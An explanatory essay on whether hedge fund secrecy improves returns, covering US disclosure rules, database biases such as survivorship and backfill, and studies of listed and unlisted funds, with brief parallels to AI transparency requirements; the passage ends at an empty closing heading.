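# Does opacity buy performance? Evidence from hedge funds and its bearing on AI transparency rules

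## What does it mean to say that opaque, unregulated funds outperform?

A hedge fund is a private fund that pools money from wealthy people and institutions and trades with far more freedom than a fund sold to the general public. Hedge funds have a reputation for secrecy, and many people believe that the managers who reveal least earn most, and that forcing them to reveal more costs their clients money. This belief combines several claims. "Opaque" can mean hidden from the public, from the fund's own clients or from the government. "Unregulated" describes what a fund may do, which is separate from what it must reveal. "Outperform" implies a comparison, but people often don't say what they are comparing the fund with.

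US securities law does not define "hedge fund". In *Goldstein, Phillip, et al v. SEC* (2006), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, cited a lawyer who had found fourteen definitions in government and industry publications, and concluded that it was easier to describe hedge funds by what they are not. They are not registered investment companies, the legal class that includes mutual funds. A fund can stay outside that class either by having no more than a hundred owners and making no public offering, or by admitting only investors rich enough to count as "qualified".

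Funds that stay outside the regulations can make trades that, according to the court, the law bars mutual funds from making. One is buying with borrowed money, which enlarges both gains and losses. Another is short selling, in which the manager sells a borrowed security and hopes to buy it back later at a lower price. Holding some securities while shorting others reduces exposure to the market as a whole, and this "hedging" gave the funds their name.

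Hedge fund clients pay high fees and cannot easily leave. They typically pay 1–2% of assets a year plus 15–20% of profits, according to *Hedge Funds*, an investor guide from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator. Often they can withdraw money only four times a year, after an initial lock-up of a year or more. An individual generally needs an income of $200,000 or a net worth of $1 million to invest. *The SEC's Ambitious Deregulatory Rulemaking Agenda*, by the lawyers Larkin and Mahon (2026), notes that these thresholds have not changed since 1982. Public funds generally cannot charge a share of profits, though the SEC proposed loosening that ban in *Investment Adviser Performance-Based Compensation Modernization* (2026). The profit share gives hedge fund managers a reason to gamble, because they take up to a fifth of the gains without paying back the same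 share of the losses. Hedge funds were never literally unregulated, since the laws against fraud apply to them and their managers owe the fund a duty of loyalty.

### Return, risk-adjusted return and alpha

A hypothetical fund starts the year with $100 million and earns 17% before fees. The manager takes 2% of the opening assets, then a fifth of the remaining $15 million profit. Clients keep $12 million, a return of 12%. Stocks return 10% that year, so the manager can truthfully advertise that the fund beat the market by two percentage points.

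Now suppose that the manager borrowed, so that the fund tends to move 1.2% whenever the market moves 1%, and that safe government bills paid 4%. An investor could have had the same exposure by borrowing a little and buying an index fund, and would have earned

4% + 1.2 × (10% − 4%) = 11.2%.

Alpha is what remains of the return after that subtraction, which here is 12% − 11.2%, or 0.8 points. The Sharpe ratio is a cruder way to adjust for risk. It divides the return above the safe rate by the standard deviation of returns, which measures the size of their usual swings. If the standard deviation is 20% for the fund and 15% for the market, the fund's ratio is 8/20 and the market's is 6/15, both equal to 0.4. So in the same year, the fund beat the market by two points on raw return, beat it by 0.8 points on alpha, and tied it on the Sharpe ratio.

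Fees also affect whether the fund outperformed. Its alpha was 5.8 points before fees, and the manager took five of them. A researcher who asks whether the manager had skill and a client who asks whether the investment was worth making can reasonably disagree about this fund.

Alpha also depends on which risks the analyst adjusts for. Any return from a risk the analyst leaves out stays in alpha and looks like skill.

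### Secrecy, light regulation and three audiences

Hedge funds differ from mutual funds in their tools, fees and clients as well as in what they disclose. A hedge fund manager could publish every position daily and still borrow, sell short and charge a fifth of the profits. So even if hedge funds as a class beat mutual funds, that alone would not show that secrecy was the reason. A fair test would compare funds that have the same freedoms but disclose different amounts, or the same funds before and after a disclosure rule.

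US regulation combines disclosure with other duties. Honigsberg (2019), in *Hedge Fund Regulation and Fund Governance*, separates three effects of registering a fund's adviser (the firm that manages it) with the SEC. The adviser takes on compliance duties, such as appointing a chief compliance officer and keeping records for five years. It must make public disclosures. It also faces inspections, which covered between 11% and 18% of advisers each year from 2004 to 2015. Much of the regime is "comply or explain", meaning that an adviser with a serious conflict of interest must report the conflict but need not remove it.

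Disclosure in turn has three possible audiences, and a fund may be closed to one and open to another.

*Opacity to the public* is the familiar kind, and the one that could keep ideas from competitors.

*Opacity to clients* is more surprising, because the money is theirs, but the D.C. Circuit described hedge funds as typically secretive "even to their own investors". Clients can read a fund's public filings, but for its positions and risks they depend on its offering documents and whatever else they can negotiate. The traditional defence of this arrangement is that rich and expert investors can look after themselves. Honigsberg reports the objection that most of the investors are institutions, whose staff invest other people's money and may not press hard enough on their behalf.

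*Opacity to the regulator* concerns what the government can see, whether or not the public can see it too. In the United States, most of that information comes from three filings.

| Filing | Who can read it | What it holds | Who files it (late 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form ADV | Anyone | Managers, clients, accounting practices, conflicts of interest, disciplinary history | Registered advisers, and some smaller advisers exempt from full registration |
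| Form PF | Federal regulators, in confidence | Operations, strategies and risk exposures of private funds | Registered advisers with at least $150 million in private funds |
| Form 13F | Anyone, within 45 days of the quarter's end | US-traded stocks and certain other securities the manager holds | Managers with at least $100 million in such securities |

Form ADV does not require advisers to disclose performance, but it does provide other useful information. Honigsberg found that, of the advisers that filed it between 2001 and 2015, 21% disclosed a crime or regulatory infraction and 28% disclosed that they had no annual audit by an independent accountant.

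Form 13F gives the public a one-sided view of a manager's positions. According to SEC staff in *Frequently Asked Questions About Form 13F* (2026), managers leave out short positions and do not subtract them from what they own. A manager who owns $50 million of a company's shares and has sold short $60 million of the same shares reports a $50 million holding, so a reader would mistake a net bet against the company for a bet on it. Managers can also ask the SEC to keep a holding off the public form, initially for up to a year, if publication would reveal a trading programme still under way.

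No row of the table gives the public a fund's returns. Researchers mostly get those from commercial databases, to which managers report.

### How the US rules changed

The modern rules go back to the near-collapse of Long-Term Capital Management in 1998. The Connecticut fund had more than $125 billion in assets at its peak, and it endangered many of the large institutions that had lent to it. At the time, most hedge fund managers avoided registration through an exemption for advisers with fewer than fifteen clients. The SEC counted each fund as one client, so a manager with ten funds and a thousand investors had ten clients.

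In December 2004, with two of its five commissioners dissenting, the SEC told managers to count the investors instead. It cited a 260% increase in hedge fund assets over five years, a rise in fraud cases, and ordinary people's growing exposure to hedge funds through pension funds and other pooled investments. Most managers had to register by February 2006.

Phillip Goldstein, whose firm ran a hedge fund, sued the SEC over its registration rule and won in June 2006. The D.C. Circuit reasoned that a manager advises the fund and owes the duty of loyalty to the fund, not to each investor. The SEC could not explain why "client" should have a different meaning for registration than for that duty. The agency chose not to appeal and let newly registered advisers withdraw their registration without penalty until January 2007.

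Congress restored registration in the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, its main response to the financial crisis. Under the SEC's rules of June 2011, most hedge fund advisers had to register again. A smaller group, the exempt reporting advisers, had to file Form ADV but were exempt from inspections and the compliance duties, so researchers had a rare chance to study the effects of disclosure alone. Dodd-Frank also led to Form PF. Restrepo, in *The economic consequences of hedge fund regulation*, recounts the industry's objection that the new duties were costly and that sophisticated investors did not need them. Most funds also said they would absorb the compliance costs without reducing their clients' profits, which is hard to reconcile with the warning that regulation would hurt returns. Because registration was required, then dropped, then required again, economists have been able to measure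 its effect on reported returns.

Since then the SEC has tried to widen disclosure and then to narrow it, but neither effort had changed much by late 2026. In 2024 it adopted a more detailed Form PF together with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees derivatives markets. The two agencies have postponed that version four times, most recently to July 2027, and advisers may keep filing the older form until then (CFTC and SEC, *Form PF; Reporting Requirements for All Filers and Large Hedge Fund Advisers*, 2026). The SEC's *Proposed Amendments to Form PF* (2026) would raise the filing threshold from $150 million to $1 billion, and the threshold for the extra reports due from large hedge fund advisers from $1.5 billion to $10 billion. The agencies estimate that nearly half of current filers would no longer have to file, while the form would still cover over 90% of private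 fund assets (reported by the law firm Orrick, 2026).

Form 13F has changed even less. In 2020 the SEC proposed raising the form's filing threshold to $3.5 billion, which would have excused roughly 90% of filers, according to the journalist Whyte's *Is Hedge Fund Secrecy a Sign of Skill — Or a Red Flag?* (2020). The threshold is still $100 million, and Ropes & Gray's *SEC Announces 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026) lists no planned change to it. A newer rule would make managers report their short positions to the SEC, but an appeals court sent it back for a better economic analysis, and managers need not comply before January 2028.

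### Why secrecy might help, and what else could produce a good record

The best argument for secrecy is that a trading idea is very hard to protect in any other way. In *SAP America, Inc. v. Investpic, LLC* (2018), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for US patent cases, refused to protect a set of methods for statistically analyzing investment information. The judges held that being "brilliant" does not make such a technique eligible for a patent. A drug company can publish its formula and still sue anyone who copies it, but a fund manager has little protection other than secrecy.

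Copying a strategy also removes much of the profit from it. Suppose a manager works out that a share trading at $50 is worth $60 and needs six weeks to buy a large stake without moving the price. If rivals find out in the second week, they buy too, the price climbs to $58, and most of the profit on the remaining purchases is gone. Glode and Green model this danger in *Information Spillovers and Performance Persistence for Hedge Funds*. In their model, profits come from an innovative strategy or a newly emerging sector rather than the manager's personal talent, so rivals can profit from learning about the strategy. Managers seem to act on the same worry. Agarwal and colleagues, in *Uncovering Hedge Fund Skill from the Portfolio Holdings They Hide*, conclude that managers keep holdings off the public Form 13F mainly to protect private information.

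The argument works only against disclosure that reaches competitors. It is strong against Form 13F, which is public, weaker against disclosure to clients, who may pass the information on, and very weak against Form PF, which stays with the government unless someone leaks it. The remaining objection to Form PF is the burden of compliance. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, raised it when the agency proposed to cut the form back, saying that earlier amendments were distracting advisers "from their core investment functions". Evidence that compliance takes up advisers' time is not evidence that disclosure gives away their ideas, and the reverse is also true.

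Success may also lead to opacity, rather than the other way around. A consultant whom Whyte quotes observed that less transparent managers "tend to be managers that have done very well", and so can dictate how much they disclose. If managers can refuse questions because they have plenty of willing clients, forcing them to answer need not lower anyone's returns.

A good record may also have nothing to do with skill. One possible explanation is survivorship bias. If funds that collapse drop out of the databases, the average return of the remaining funds overstates what investors as a group earned. Reported returns may also be wrong, because hedge funds often hold assets that seldom trade, which gives managers room to smooth or inflate the returns. At the extreme, a manager can invent them. Or the fund may carry tail risk, an exposure to rare and very large losses. A manager who in effect sells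 insurance against market crashes collects premiums every month and shows steady alpha until a crash comes. Secrecy makes each of these problems harder to detect, so a correlation between secrecy and reported performance would fit any of them about as well as it fits the theory that secrecy protects valuable trading ideas.

Opponents of AI transparency requirements, which legally oblige developers to publish or report information, make a similar argument. They claim that disclosure reveals ideas to rivals and takes up staff time, putting the developers who must comply at a disadvantage. As with hedge funds, outsiders judge these developers partly by results the developers chose to release.

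## How much of the reported performance comes from missing failures?

No one holds a complete record of what hedge funds have earned. Researchers use commercial databases, whose vendors collect monthly returns from fund managers and sell them to investors. Mutual funds have to publish their performance, but a hedge fund manager can choose whether to report, when to start, which database to use and when to stop.

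Managers report to databases mainly to find clients. *Hedge Funds: The Living and the Dead* (Liang, 2000) notes that hedge funds could not advertise to the public, which made a database entry an important way to reach investors. In return, according to *Inferring Reporting-Related Biases in Hedge Fund Databases from Hedge Fund Equity Holdings* (Agarwal, Fos and Jiang, 2009), managers give up some secrecy and agree to supply the same figures at fixed intervals, including the bad ones. Managers with good records have the most to gain from reporting.

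No single database covers the industry. In the late 1990s Liang compared two of the largest, HFR and TASS. TASS staff solicited about half of the funds they tracked, while HFR mostly waited for managers to come forward. HFR had 1,162 funds and TASS had 1,627, but only 465 appeared in both. Monthly returns for the shared funds matched exactly less than half the time, though most differences were small enough to be rounding. Agarwal and colleagues later merged five databases into a list of 11,417 funds and found 71% of them in only one database.

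### Survivorship bias

Suppose that a database covers ten funds. Six earn 12% and survive. The other four lose 3% and close, and the vendor deletes them. Anyone who looks up the average now finds 12%, but the ten funds together earned

(6 × 12% − 4 × 3%) / 10 = 6%.

Leaving out the funds that closed doubled the apparent return, adding six percentage points. This error equals the share of funds that closed (40%) multiplied by the gap in average returns between the surviving funds and those that closed (15 points). Some researchers publish the gap and others publish the error, and readers often confuse the two.

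Hedge funds close often enough for missing failures to matter. *Hedge Funds: A Dynamic Industry in Transition* (Getmansky, Lee and Lo, 2015) reports that 47% never reach their fifth anniversary. The bias is not always upward, because a successful manager may also stop reporting after raising all the money the strategy can absorb. Liang's data suggest that failures outweighed these successful departures, although some early researchers thought the two roughly cancelled out. In the two years before funds left the TASS database, their returns fell steadily, and in their last reported month the funds lost 0.66% on average.

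To correct the bias, researchers include dead funds in their samples. HFR and TASS began keeping records of these funds only in 1994, so careful studies start in that year. The best-known estimate comes from Malkiel and Saha (2005). In *Hedge Funds: Risk and Return*, they used TASS data to put the gap between live and dead funds' returns at 8.4 percentage points a year, and concluded that hedge funds are riskier and earn less than people commonly suppose. In a 2004 draft, whose figures differ somewhat from the published ones, they found that only 124 of the 604 funds reporting in 1996 were still alive in 2004. In the same draft, surviving hedge funds beat all hedge funds by 3.7 points a year from 1996 to 2003, while surviving mutual funds beat all mutual funds by 1.2 points. Mandatory reporting by mutual funds probably explains some of that difference, but hedge funds also take more varied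 risks and so have worse failures to leave out.

Keeping dead funds in a database does not always remove survivorship bias. Tremont Capital, which had its own hedge fund database, bought TASS in 1999 and added many of its funds to TASS over the next two and a half years. Funds that had died before the end of March 1999 were not transferred. Aggarwal and Jorion (2010), in *Hidden Survivorship in Hedge Fund Returns*, estimate that 60% of the funds added to TASS between April 1999 and November 2001 were survivors of this kind, and that the resulting bias averages more than 5 percentage points a year. A researcher who downloaded TASS, dead funds included, would have had no obvious sign of this bias.

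Aggarwal and Jorion recommend excluding these histories. Joenväärä, Kauppila and colleagues (2019) report in *Hedge Fund Performance* that the economists Fung and Hsieh take a different view. Fung and Hsieh argue that the entry date in TASS ignores a fund's earlier time in Tremont's database, so some of the older returns may not be backfilled, and discarding them wastes good data. Both points can be true, since a manager may have reported a return on time even if the fund is in the sample only because it survived.

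### Backfill bias

A manager who joins a database can usually add the fund's earlier returns. Since managers tend to join after a good run, these backfilled returns are better than the ones that follow. If a fund earned 14% a year for three years, then joined a database and earned 7% a year for the next six, its nine-year average would be 9.3%, but an investor who found it through the database would have earned 7%. As with survivorship, the error is a share multiplied by a gap. Here, a third of the record is backfilled and those returns were seven points higher than the rest, so the error is 2.3 points.

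*The Fix is In* (Jorion and Schwarz, 2017) reports that Malkiel and Saha estimated the gap between backfilled and other returns at 7.3 points a year for 1995 to 2003. Backfilling inflated the average return by less than that, because only some of the returns were backfilled.

The usual correction for backfill is to drop the first 12 or 24 months of every fund's record. Jorion and Schwarz tested it on the 2016 versions of HFR and TASS, which together held more than 34,000 funds, and found that it works badly. Dropping 12 months cut the share of backfilled returns by 18%, and dropping 24 months cut it by 28%. Backfill periods vary too much for a fixed cutoff to work well. About 40% of funds had backfilled more than two years, and funds with long backfilled histories also had some of the highest returns.

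Jorion and Schwarz instead discard all returns from before the date a fund joined the database. This is difficult because TASS stopped recording that date in March 2011 and left the field blank for later entrants. A typical program treats the blank as "no backfill" and keeps every return. Jorion and Schwarz recovered the missing dates by comparing monthly snapshots of the database. For databases that never published the dates, they inferred them from fund identification numbers, which vendors tend to assign in the order funds join.

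Backfill can also distort comparisons between funds. Jorion and Schwarz think that leftover backfill probably explains why earlier researchers found that small, young funds do better than others. Funds are small and young before they join a database, which is when the backfilled returns occur. Backfill also affects comparisons involving funds that charge high fees or restrict withdrawals. Managers with excellent early results can impose tougher terms when they list, so a researcher who includes those results will conclude that tough terms predict high returns. Once Jorion and Schwarz removed the backfill, most of that relationship disappeared.

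Neither point is settled. Aggarwal and Jorion also studied new funds that began reporting within 180 days of opening and so had few earlier returns to backfill. According to a summary by the investment researcher Steve LeCompte, these funds earned an alpha of 4.31% in their first year, which fell to 0.38% after the second year. Joenväärä and colleagues remove backfilled returns when they compare databases and still find higher risk-adjusted returns at funds with tighter withdrawal limits and higher performance fees.

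### Incubation bias

A sponsor starts five small funds with its own money. None of the managers has any skill, and each fund's annual return is a random draw with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10%. After one year, the sponsor closes the four worst funds and shows investors the best.

If the returns are independent and follow a normal distribution, the best of five returns averages 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the sponsor can expect to show a gain of about 11.6%. The chance that at least one of the five makes money is 31 in 32, but the winner's expected return for the following year is zero.

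A longer record reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Over three years, the standard deviation of each fund's average annual return shrinks to about 5.8%, and the best of the five still averages about 6.7% a year. Starting ten funds instead of five makes the problem worse, raising the best fund's expected one-year return to 15.4%. The same arithmetic would apply to an AI developer that trained ten models and published results only for the best one.

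Incubation overlaps with backfill, since the sponsor usually adds the winner's private record when the fund joins a database. With incubation, though, the losing funds never enter any database, so researchers can't restore their returns and can only discard the winner's early ones.

Direct evidence on how often sponsors incubate funds comes mostly from mutual funds. Evans, cited by Jorion and Schwarz, found that 23% of US stock mutual funds had been incubated. Before they opened to the public, those funds beat the others by 9.8 percentage points a year, or by 1.4 to 3.5 points after adjusting for risk. So even sponsors in a heavily regulated industry can hide their failed trials. Jorion and Schwarz believe that incubation is more common among hedge funds, because 60% of them have backfilled histories of over a year. Many hedge funds therefore had a long private period, but we can't tell from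 that figure how many sister funds closed during it.

### Delisting bias

Long-Term Capital Management lost 92% of its capital between October 1997 and October 1998. According to Malkiel and Saha's draft, the fund reported none of those losses to the databases. Keeping dead funds in the databases would not have fixed the omission, because the fund's record would have ended before the collapse.

Since the missing returns are not in the database, researchers have to guess them or find them elsewhere. Posthuma and van der Sluis calculated that if every departing fund had lost 50% in the month after it stopped reporting, the industry's average return would fall by more than six percentage points a year. The 50% loss is a guess, and a severe one, especially since some departing funds are doing well.

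Jorion and Schwarz found a way to observe some of the missing returns. Managers who report to several databases often leave one before the others, so a fund's returns may still appear in the second database after it stops reporting to the first. CXO Advisory, an investment research site, summarizes the results, which cover 9,970 funds in three databases from 1994 to 2008. About 12% of funds stopped reporting each year. Those that had left one database but not another returned about −3.5% a year. Averaged over all funds, the missing returns inflated reported performance by 0.35 to 1 percentage point a year, and the summary recommends deducting half a point from published hedge fund indexes. The method misses funds that left every database at once, which may have performed worst.

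Other estimates range from almost nothing to several points. Yang, Havranek and colleagues (2024) cite one of 0.02 points a year in *Where Have All the Alphas Gone?* LeCompte reports that Kaiser and Haberfelner put the figure at 2.3 points for 2002 to 2010, with a peak of 11 points during the financial crisis.

### Entry and exit in the mandatory filings

Agarwal and colleagues used stock holdings disclosed on Form 13F to test how managers time their reporting to databases. Large managers must file the form whether or not they report to a database. The researchers identified 1,199 hedge fund companies that filed it between 1980 and 2008 and matched them to the five merged databases. They then used the holdings to estimate each company's monthly stock returns relative to the market before and after it began reporting to a database, and before and after it stopped.

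Performance was 0.73 percentage points a month lower after companies began reporting, and 0.28 points a month lower after they stopped. The first drop supports the backfill explanation, in which managers start reporting after a good run that does not last. Clients also tended to withdraw money after a company stopped reporting, which would be surprising if most managers stopped because they had no room for more clients.

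The researchers measured the performance of the stocks, not clients' returns, because the form omits short positions and most other assets, and they could not see fees or trades within a quarter. The measured drop after exit is probably too small, because a company whose stock holdings collapse can fall below the filing threshold and stop filing the form too.

### What correction does to the average

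In *The ABCs of Hedge Funds*, Ibbotson, Chen and Zhu (2011) corrected for both survivorship and backfill bias, using about 8,400 funds in TASS from 1995 to 2009. The corrections lowered the average return after fees from 14.88% to 7.70% a year. The S&P 500 index of US stocks returned 8.04% a year over the same period, so the corrections put the funds' average return slightly below the index instead of almost seven percentage points above it.

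Ibbotson and colleagues still found a positive alpha after the correction. They attributed 4.70 percentage points of the corrected return to market exposure and the remaining 3.00 to alpha. Hedge funds could trail the stock market and still have a positive alpha because they took less market risk than someone who owned only stocks. Without the correction, and assuming the same 4.70 points for market exposure, alpha would have appeared to be about 10%.

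Getmansky, Lee and Lo also found that the two corrections together removed about half of the reported return. Their average return for 1996 to 2014 fell from 12.6% to 6.3%, according to CXO Advisory.

| Researchers | Data | Quantity | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang | HFR, to July 1997 | Survivors minus all funds | 0.6 |
| Liang | TASS, to July 1998 | Survivors minus all funds | 2.24 |
| Malkiel and Saha | TASS, 1996–2003 | Live funds minus dead funds | 8.4 |
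| Malkiel and Saha | TASS, 1995–2003 | Backfilled returns minus the rest | 7.3 |
| Aggarwal and Jorion | TASS, funds added 1999–2001 | Hidden survivorship | Over 5 |
| Jorion and Schwarz | Three databases, 1994–2008 | Delisting bias, averaged over all funds | 0.35–1 |
| Ibbotson and colleagues | TASS, 1995–2009 | Survivorship and backfill combined | 7.2 |
| Getmansky, Lee and Lo | TASS, 1996–2014 | Survivorship and backfill combined | 6.3 |

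Much of the disagreement comes from definitions. In Liang's HFR sample, the estimate was 0.6 points when he compared survivors with all funds, but 11.22 points when he used an earlier team's method and compared survivors with dead funds. The two Malkiel and Saha figures are gaps between groups of returns, so subtracting them from an average return would be a mistake. Together they add up to 15.7 points, more than the whole uncorrected return that Ibbotson and colleagues found.

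Databases also differ in how many failures they keep. In Liang's sample, dead funds made up 26% of TASS but only 9.5% of HFR. HFR seemed to have little survivorship bias partly because it contained few dead funds to measure it with. Liang also found 30 funds that HFR listed as alive although their returns had already stopped.

Estimates of backfill bias also depend on the period studied, because backfilled returns were more common in the 1990s than in the following decade. In Malkiel and Saha's draft, backfilled returns made up the vast majority from 1994 to 1997, and returns reported on time became the majority only from 2001. Kaiser and Haberfelner put the bias at only 0.7 percentage points a year for 2002 to 2010, while the earlier estimates that Yang and colleagues review range from 1 to 4 points.

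Van Hedge Fund Advisors, which published one of the indexes that Malkiel and Saha criticized, disputed some of this in *Historical Hedge Fund Returns Fairly Reported*. The firm conceded that failed funds were probably the largest group missing from its index for 1988 to 1994 and that their absence had probably inflated returns slightly, but it denied that the index had backfill bias. The later work on listing dates makes it hard to deny backfill bias in general, although its size could well differ between indexes.

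### A thousand estimates of alpha

Studies of hedge funds use such varied databases, periods and methods that a critic can find one to support almost any view. Two meta-analyses, which statistically pool the results of earlier studies, are therefore especially useful. Both use the same 1,019 estimates of alpha from 74 studies published between 2001 and 2021. The estimates average 0.36% a month, or about 4.4% a year, and nearly all are after fees.

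*Is research on hedge fund performance published selectively?* (Yang, Havranek and colleagues, 2024) tests whether journals prefer flattering results. An imprecise study has to find a large alpha to reach statistical significance, so if journals reject insignificant results, the imprecise studies they publish should show larger alphas than the precise ones. The researchers found only a weak pattern of this kind. After they corrected for it, most estimates of average alpha lay between 0.30% and 0.40% a month. Studies that dealt with survivorship and backfill found lower but still positive alphas. In a 2022 version, the researchers suggested that publication bias is small because economists have no firm theory of whether alpha should be positive or negative, which may make journals more willing to publish a result of zero.

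That is reassuring about which results journals publish, but it cannot rule out errors in the data. Most of the 74 studies draw on the same few databases. If those databases all omit the same failed funds, averaging the studies will not correct for the omission.

The second meta-analysis, *Where Have All the Alphas Gone?*, examines why the estimates vary. Fees matter most, since all else equal, alphas after fees are 0.44 points a month lower than alphas before fees. Alphas are 0.20 points a month lower, or about 2.4 points a year, in studies that correct for backfill. Each additional database in a study lowers alpha by almost 0.09 points a month. Similarly, when Joenväärä and colleagues merged seven databases, they found that average returns in the individual databases were 0.58 to 1.25 points a year higher than in the merged one, mainly because no single database covers the poor performers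 well.

Surprisingly, correcting for survivorship bias makes almost no difference in this analysis. The bias could still have existed. By the time most of the studies appeared, the main data vendors had been keeping dead funds in their databases for years, so a researcher could get much of the correction without mentioning it.

Alpha is also 0.80 percentage points a month lower with the newest data than with the oldest, holding other study features constant. A simple trend line reaches zero for studies whose data centre on about 2015. Yang and colleagues estimated that a well-designed study using the most recent data would find an alpha of −0.08% a month (95% confidence interval −0.39% to 0.24%), or about −1% a year (nearly −5% to nearly 3%). This estimate is consistent with no alpha, and the top of the range falls just short of the 3% a year that Ibbotson and colleagues found for the earlier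 period.

The same researchers concluded in one paper that hedge funds make money for investors, and in the other that, on average, the funds no longer do. The first result is an average over the whole literature, while the second is an estimate for recent years.

It is less certain how much of the decline is real. The older data contain more backfill, and the usual correction leaves most of it in place. Early alphas may therefore be too high even in studies that apply the correction, which would make the decline look steeper than it was. The shrinking bias probably does not explain the whole decline, but the full 0.80 points cannot be assumed to be lost skill. Yang and colleagues suggest several causes of a real decline, including competition, more money in hedge funds and stricter transparency rules, but they do not test them against each other.

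### What survives

Joenväärä and colleagues provide the most complete evidence on alpha after correction, using seven merged databases covering 1995 to 2016. After fees, they could not distinguish the average fund's alpha from zero, whether they weighted funds equally or by size. Before fees, alpha was between 3.11% and 4.50% a year, so the average manager apparently earned more than the return on known risks but charged all of the excess in fees.

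Ibbotson and colleagues' more favourable figure of 3% after fees comes from one database and a period that ended in 2009. Rodney Sullivan's estimate for 1994 to 2019 was 1.7% a year and falling sharply, according to The Evidence-Based Investor. In an article for the Darden School of Business, Sullivan concludes that hedge funds as a group no longer appear to earn robust alpha, though some individual funds may.

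Even the alpha before fees may not all reflect skill. A newer risk model in *Hedge Fund Performance under Misspecified Models* produces substantially lower alpha than the standard models. All the database averages also omit managers who never report to any database, including some of the most secretive in the industry.

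## Do secretive funds earn more than open ones?

Two teams of economists found ways to observe the returns of managers who never report to a commercial database, but reached opposite conclusions. A third team studied managers who withhold information from their own clients and found no sign that the clients benefit.

Researchers call a fund listed if it reports to at least one commercial database, and unlisted if it reports to none. The terms do not refer to stock exchange listings.

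### Two ways to see the missing funds

A hedge fund's clients learn its returns even when the public does not. In *Out of the Dark*, Aiken, Clifford and Ellis (2013) studied one kind of client, funds of hedge funds, which pool investors' money and spread it across many hedge funds. Since 2004, those registered with the SEC have had to disclose their hedge fund holdings every quarter. The researchers used these filings to build a sample of 10,126 quarterly returns on 1,445 hedge funds, covering 2004 to 2009. When they looked for the same funds in five commercial databases, about half of the returns were in none of them.

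The listed funds did better. CFA Institute's *Out of the Dark* (2013), a digest of the paper, puts their alpha at 0.72 to 1.20 percentage points a quarter, depending on the risk model, or about 3% to 5% a year. Unlisted funds earned 0.05 points a quarter, too little to distinguish from zero. Some of the funds missing from the databases were successful, but not enough to offset the bad ones. Funds that had left the databases and kept operating returned −0.16% a quarter, 1.84 points less than funds that went on reporting.

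Hedge fund managers had no say in whether they appeared in this sample, which removes the usual self-selection. But the sample still depends on where the funds of funds chose to invest. A hedge fund that had closed to new clients, or that dealt directly with large pension funds, was probably less likely to appear.

Barth, Joenväärä and colleagues (2020), in *The Hedge Fund Industry is Bigger (and has Performed Better) Than You Think*, used the confidential Form PF instead. They merged seven commercial databases and matched the funds by name to Form ADV, which lists an SEC number for each private fund. Form PF uses the same numbers, so they could remove every fund that also reported to a database. Only the author attached to the Office of Financial Research, part of the US Treasury, saw the confidential data.

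From 2013 to 2016, unlisted funds returned 29% in total and listed funds 10%, weighted by assets. An October 2023 version of the paper extended the period to 2019. In a summary for Alpha Architect, the investment writer Larry Swedroe reports that unlisted funds returned 63% over the longer period and listed funds 20%, or about 7.2% and 2.6% a year. At the end of 2019, unlisted funds, which the databases omit, held 52.9% of the industry's net assets.

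Both groups returned far less than the US stock market, which returned 156%, but they also took much less market risk. Before fees, the average risk-adjusted return (alpha) was 0.41% a month for unlisted funds and -0.06% for listed funds. After fees, the unlisted funds' alpha was 0.35 percentage points a month higher, or about 4 points a year.

| Strategy | Listed funds, total return 2013–2019 | Unlisted funds, total return 2013–2019 |
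|---|---|---|
| Event-driven | 31% | 103% |
| Equity | 34% | 78% |
| Relative value | 16% | 53% |
| Multi-strategy | 11% | 50% |
| Credit | 10% | 45% |
| Managed futures | 8% | 19% |
| Macro | 16% | 8% |
| Other | 13% | 66% |

Unlisted funds outperformed listed ones in every strategy except macro, in which managers bet on interest rates, currencies and whole economies. The unlisted funds' choice of strategies therefore does not fully explain the overall gap.

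### Why the results conflict

Both results could be right. Some managers don't list their funds because their record is too poor to advertise, and others because they already have more willing clients than the fund can take.

Suppose listed funds earn 5% a year. Of 100 unlisted funds, 70 are small and earn 2%, and 30 are large and earn 8%. The average unlisted fund earns 3.8%, which is less than a listed fund earns. But a researcher who could see only the large unlisted funds would report that unlisted funds earn 8%, three percentage points more than listed funds.

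Form PF overrepresents large funds because advisers below its $150 million threshold do not file it. In Barth and colleagues' 2021 data, the median unlisted fund had $100 million and the median listed fund had $40 million. An unlisted fund that stayed small and failed would usually appear in neither Form PF nor the databases.

Some evidence suggests that the gap disappears among very large firms. Edelman, Fung and Hsieh (2012), in *Exploring Uncharted Territories of the Hedge Fund Industry*, collected data on the giant firms that together managed over half of the industry's assets. The giants that reported to databases resembled those that did not, and the largest differences in performance came from how much they had invested in credit markets. If that were still true, much of the gap in the Form PF data would be between large and small funds.

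Yet size does not seem to explain all of the unlisted funds' advantage. Most of it remained after Barth and colleagues adjusted for fund size, strategy, fees, past performance and limits on withdrawals. Brown, Lundblad and Volckmann (2025), in *What Do We Know About Institutional-Quality Hedge Funds?*, also found a large gap after excluding small managers. They searched the trade press and Form ADV and found 649 managers with at least $1 billion in hedge funds. More than a quarter of these managers (178) were in no commercial database. They got some of the missing returns from PivotalPath, a private company that collects hedge fund data.

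From 2013 to 2022, funds found only in PivotalPath earned an alpha of 6.9% a year, while those found only in the commercial databases earned 2.6%. Funds found in both earned 5.3%, about twice the alpha of those found only in the commercial databases, even though they had shown their returns to more outsiders than any other funds in the sample. This is hard to explain if showing returns to outsiders destroys performance.

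The paper has other limits as evidence about secrecy. A manager whose returns are in PivotalPath has shared them with a data company, so the funds found only there were less secretive than funds that report to no one but the government. The sample also includes only funds with at least one return since 2022, so it leaves out funds that failed earlier. PivotalPath itself supplied the data. Even among these big managers, the funds found only in commercial databases were on average 73% smaller than those found only in PivotalPath. Adding PivotalPath's funds to the commercial databases raised the estimated industry average alpha from 4.3% to 4.7%, a smaller effect than the 4.4-point gap suggests.

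The period may matter as much as the sample. Aiken and colleagues' data cover 2004–2009, ending with the financial crisis, while the Form PF data cover 2013–2019, when there was no such crisis. If unlisted funds tended to hold assets that pay well in calm years and badly in a crash, they would look weak in the earlier data and strong in the later data.

The mix of unlisted funds may also have changed. The number of listed funds fell from 10,348 in March 2013 to 8,103 in December 2019, while the number reporting only on Form PF rose every year. Some of the better managers may have stopped advertising once they had enough clients. The two datasets do not overlap in time, so comparing them cannot show how much each explanation contributes.

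### How much of the lead is skill?

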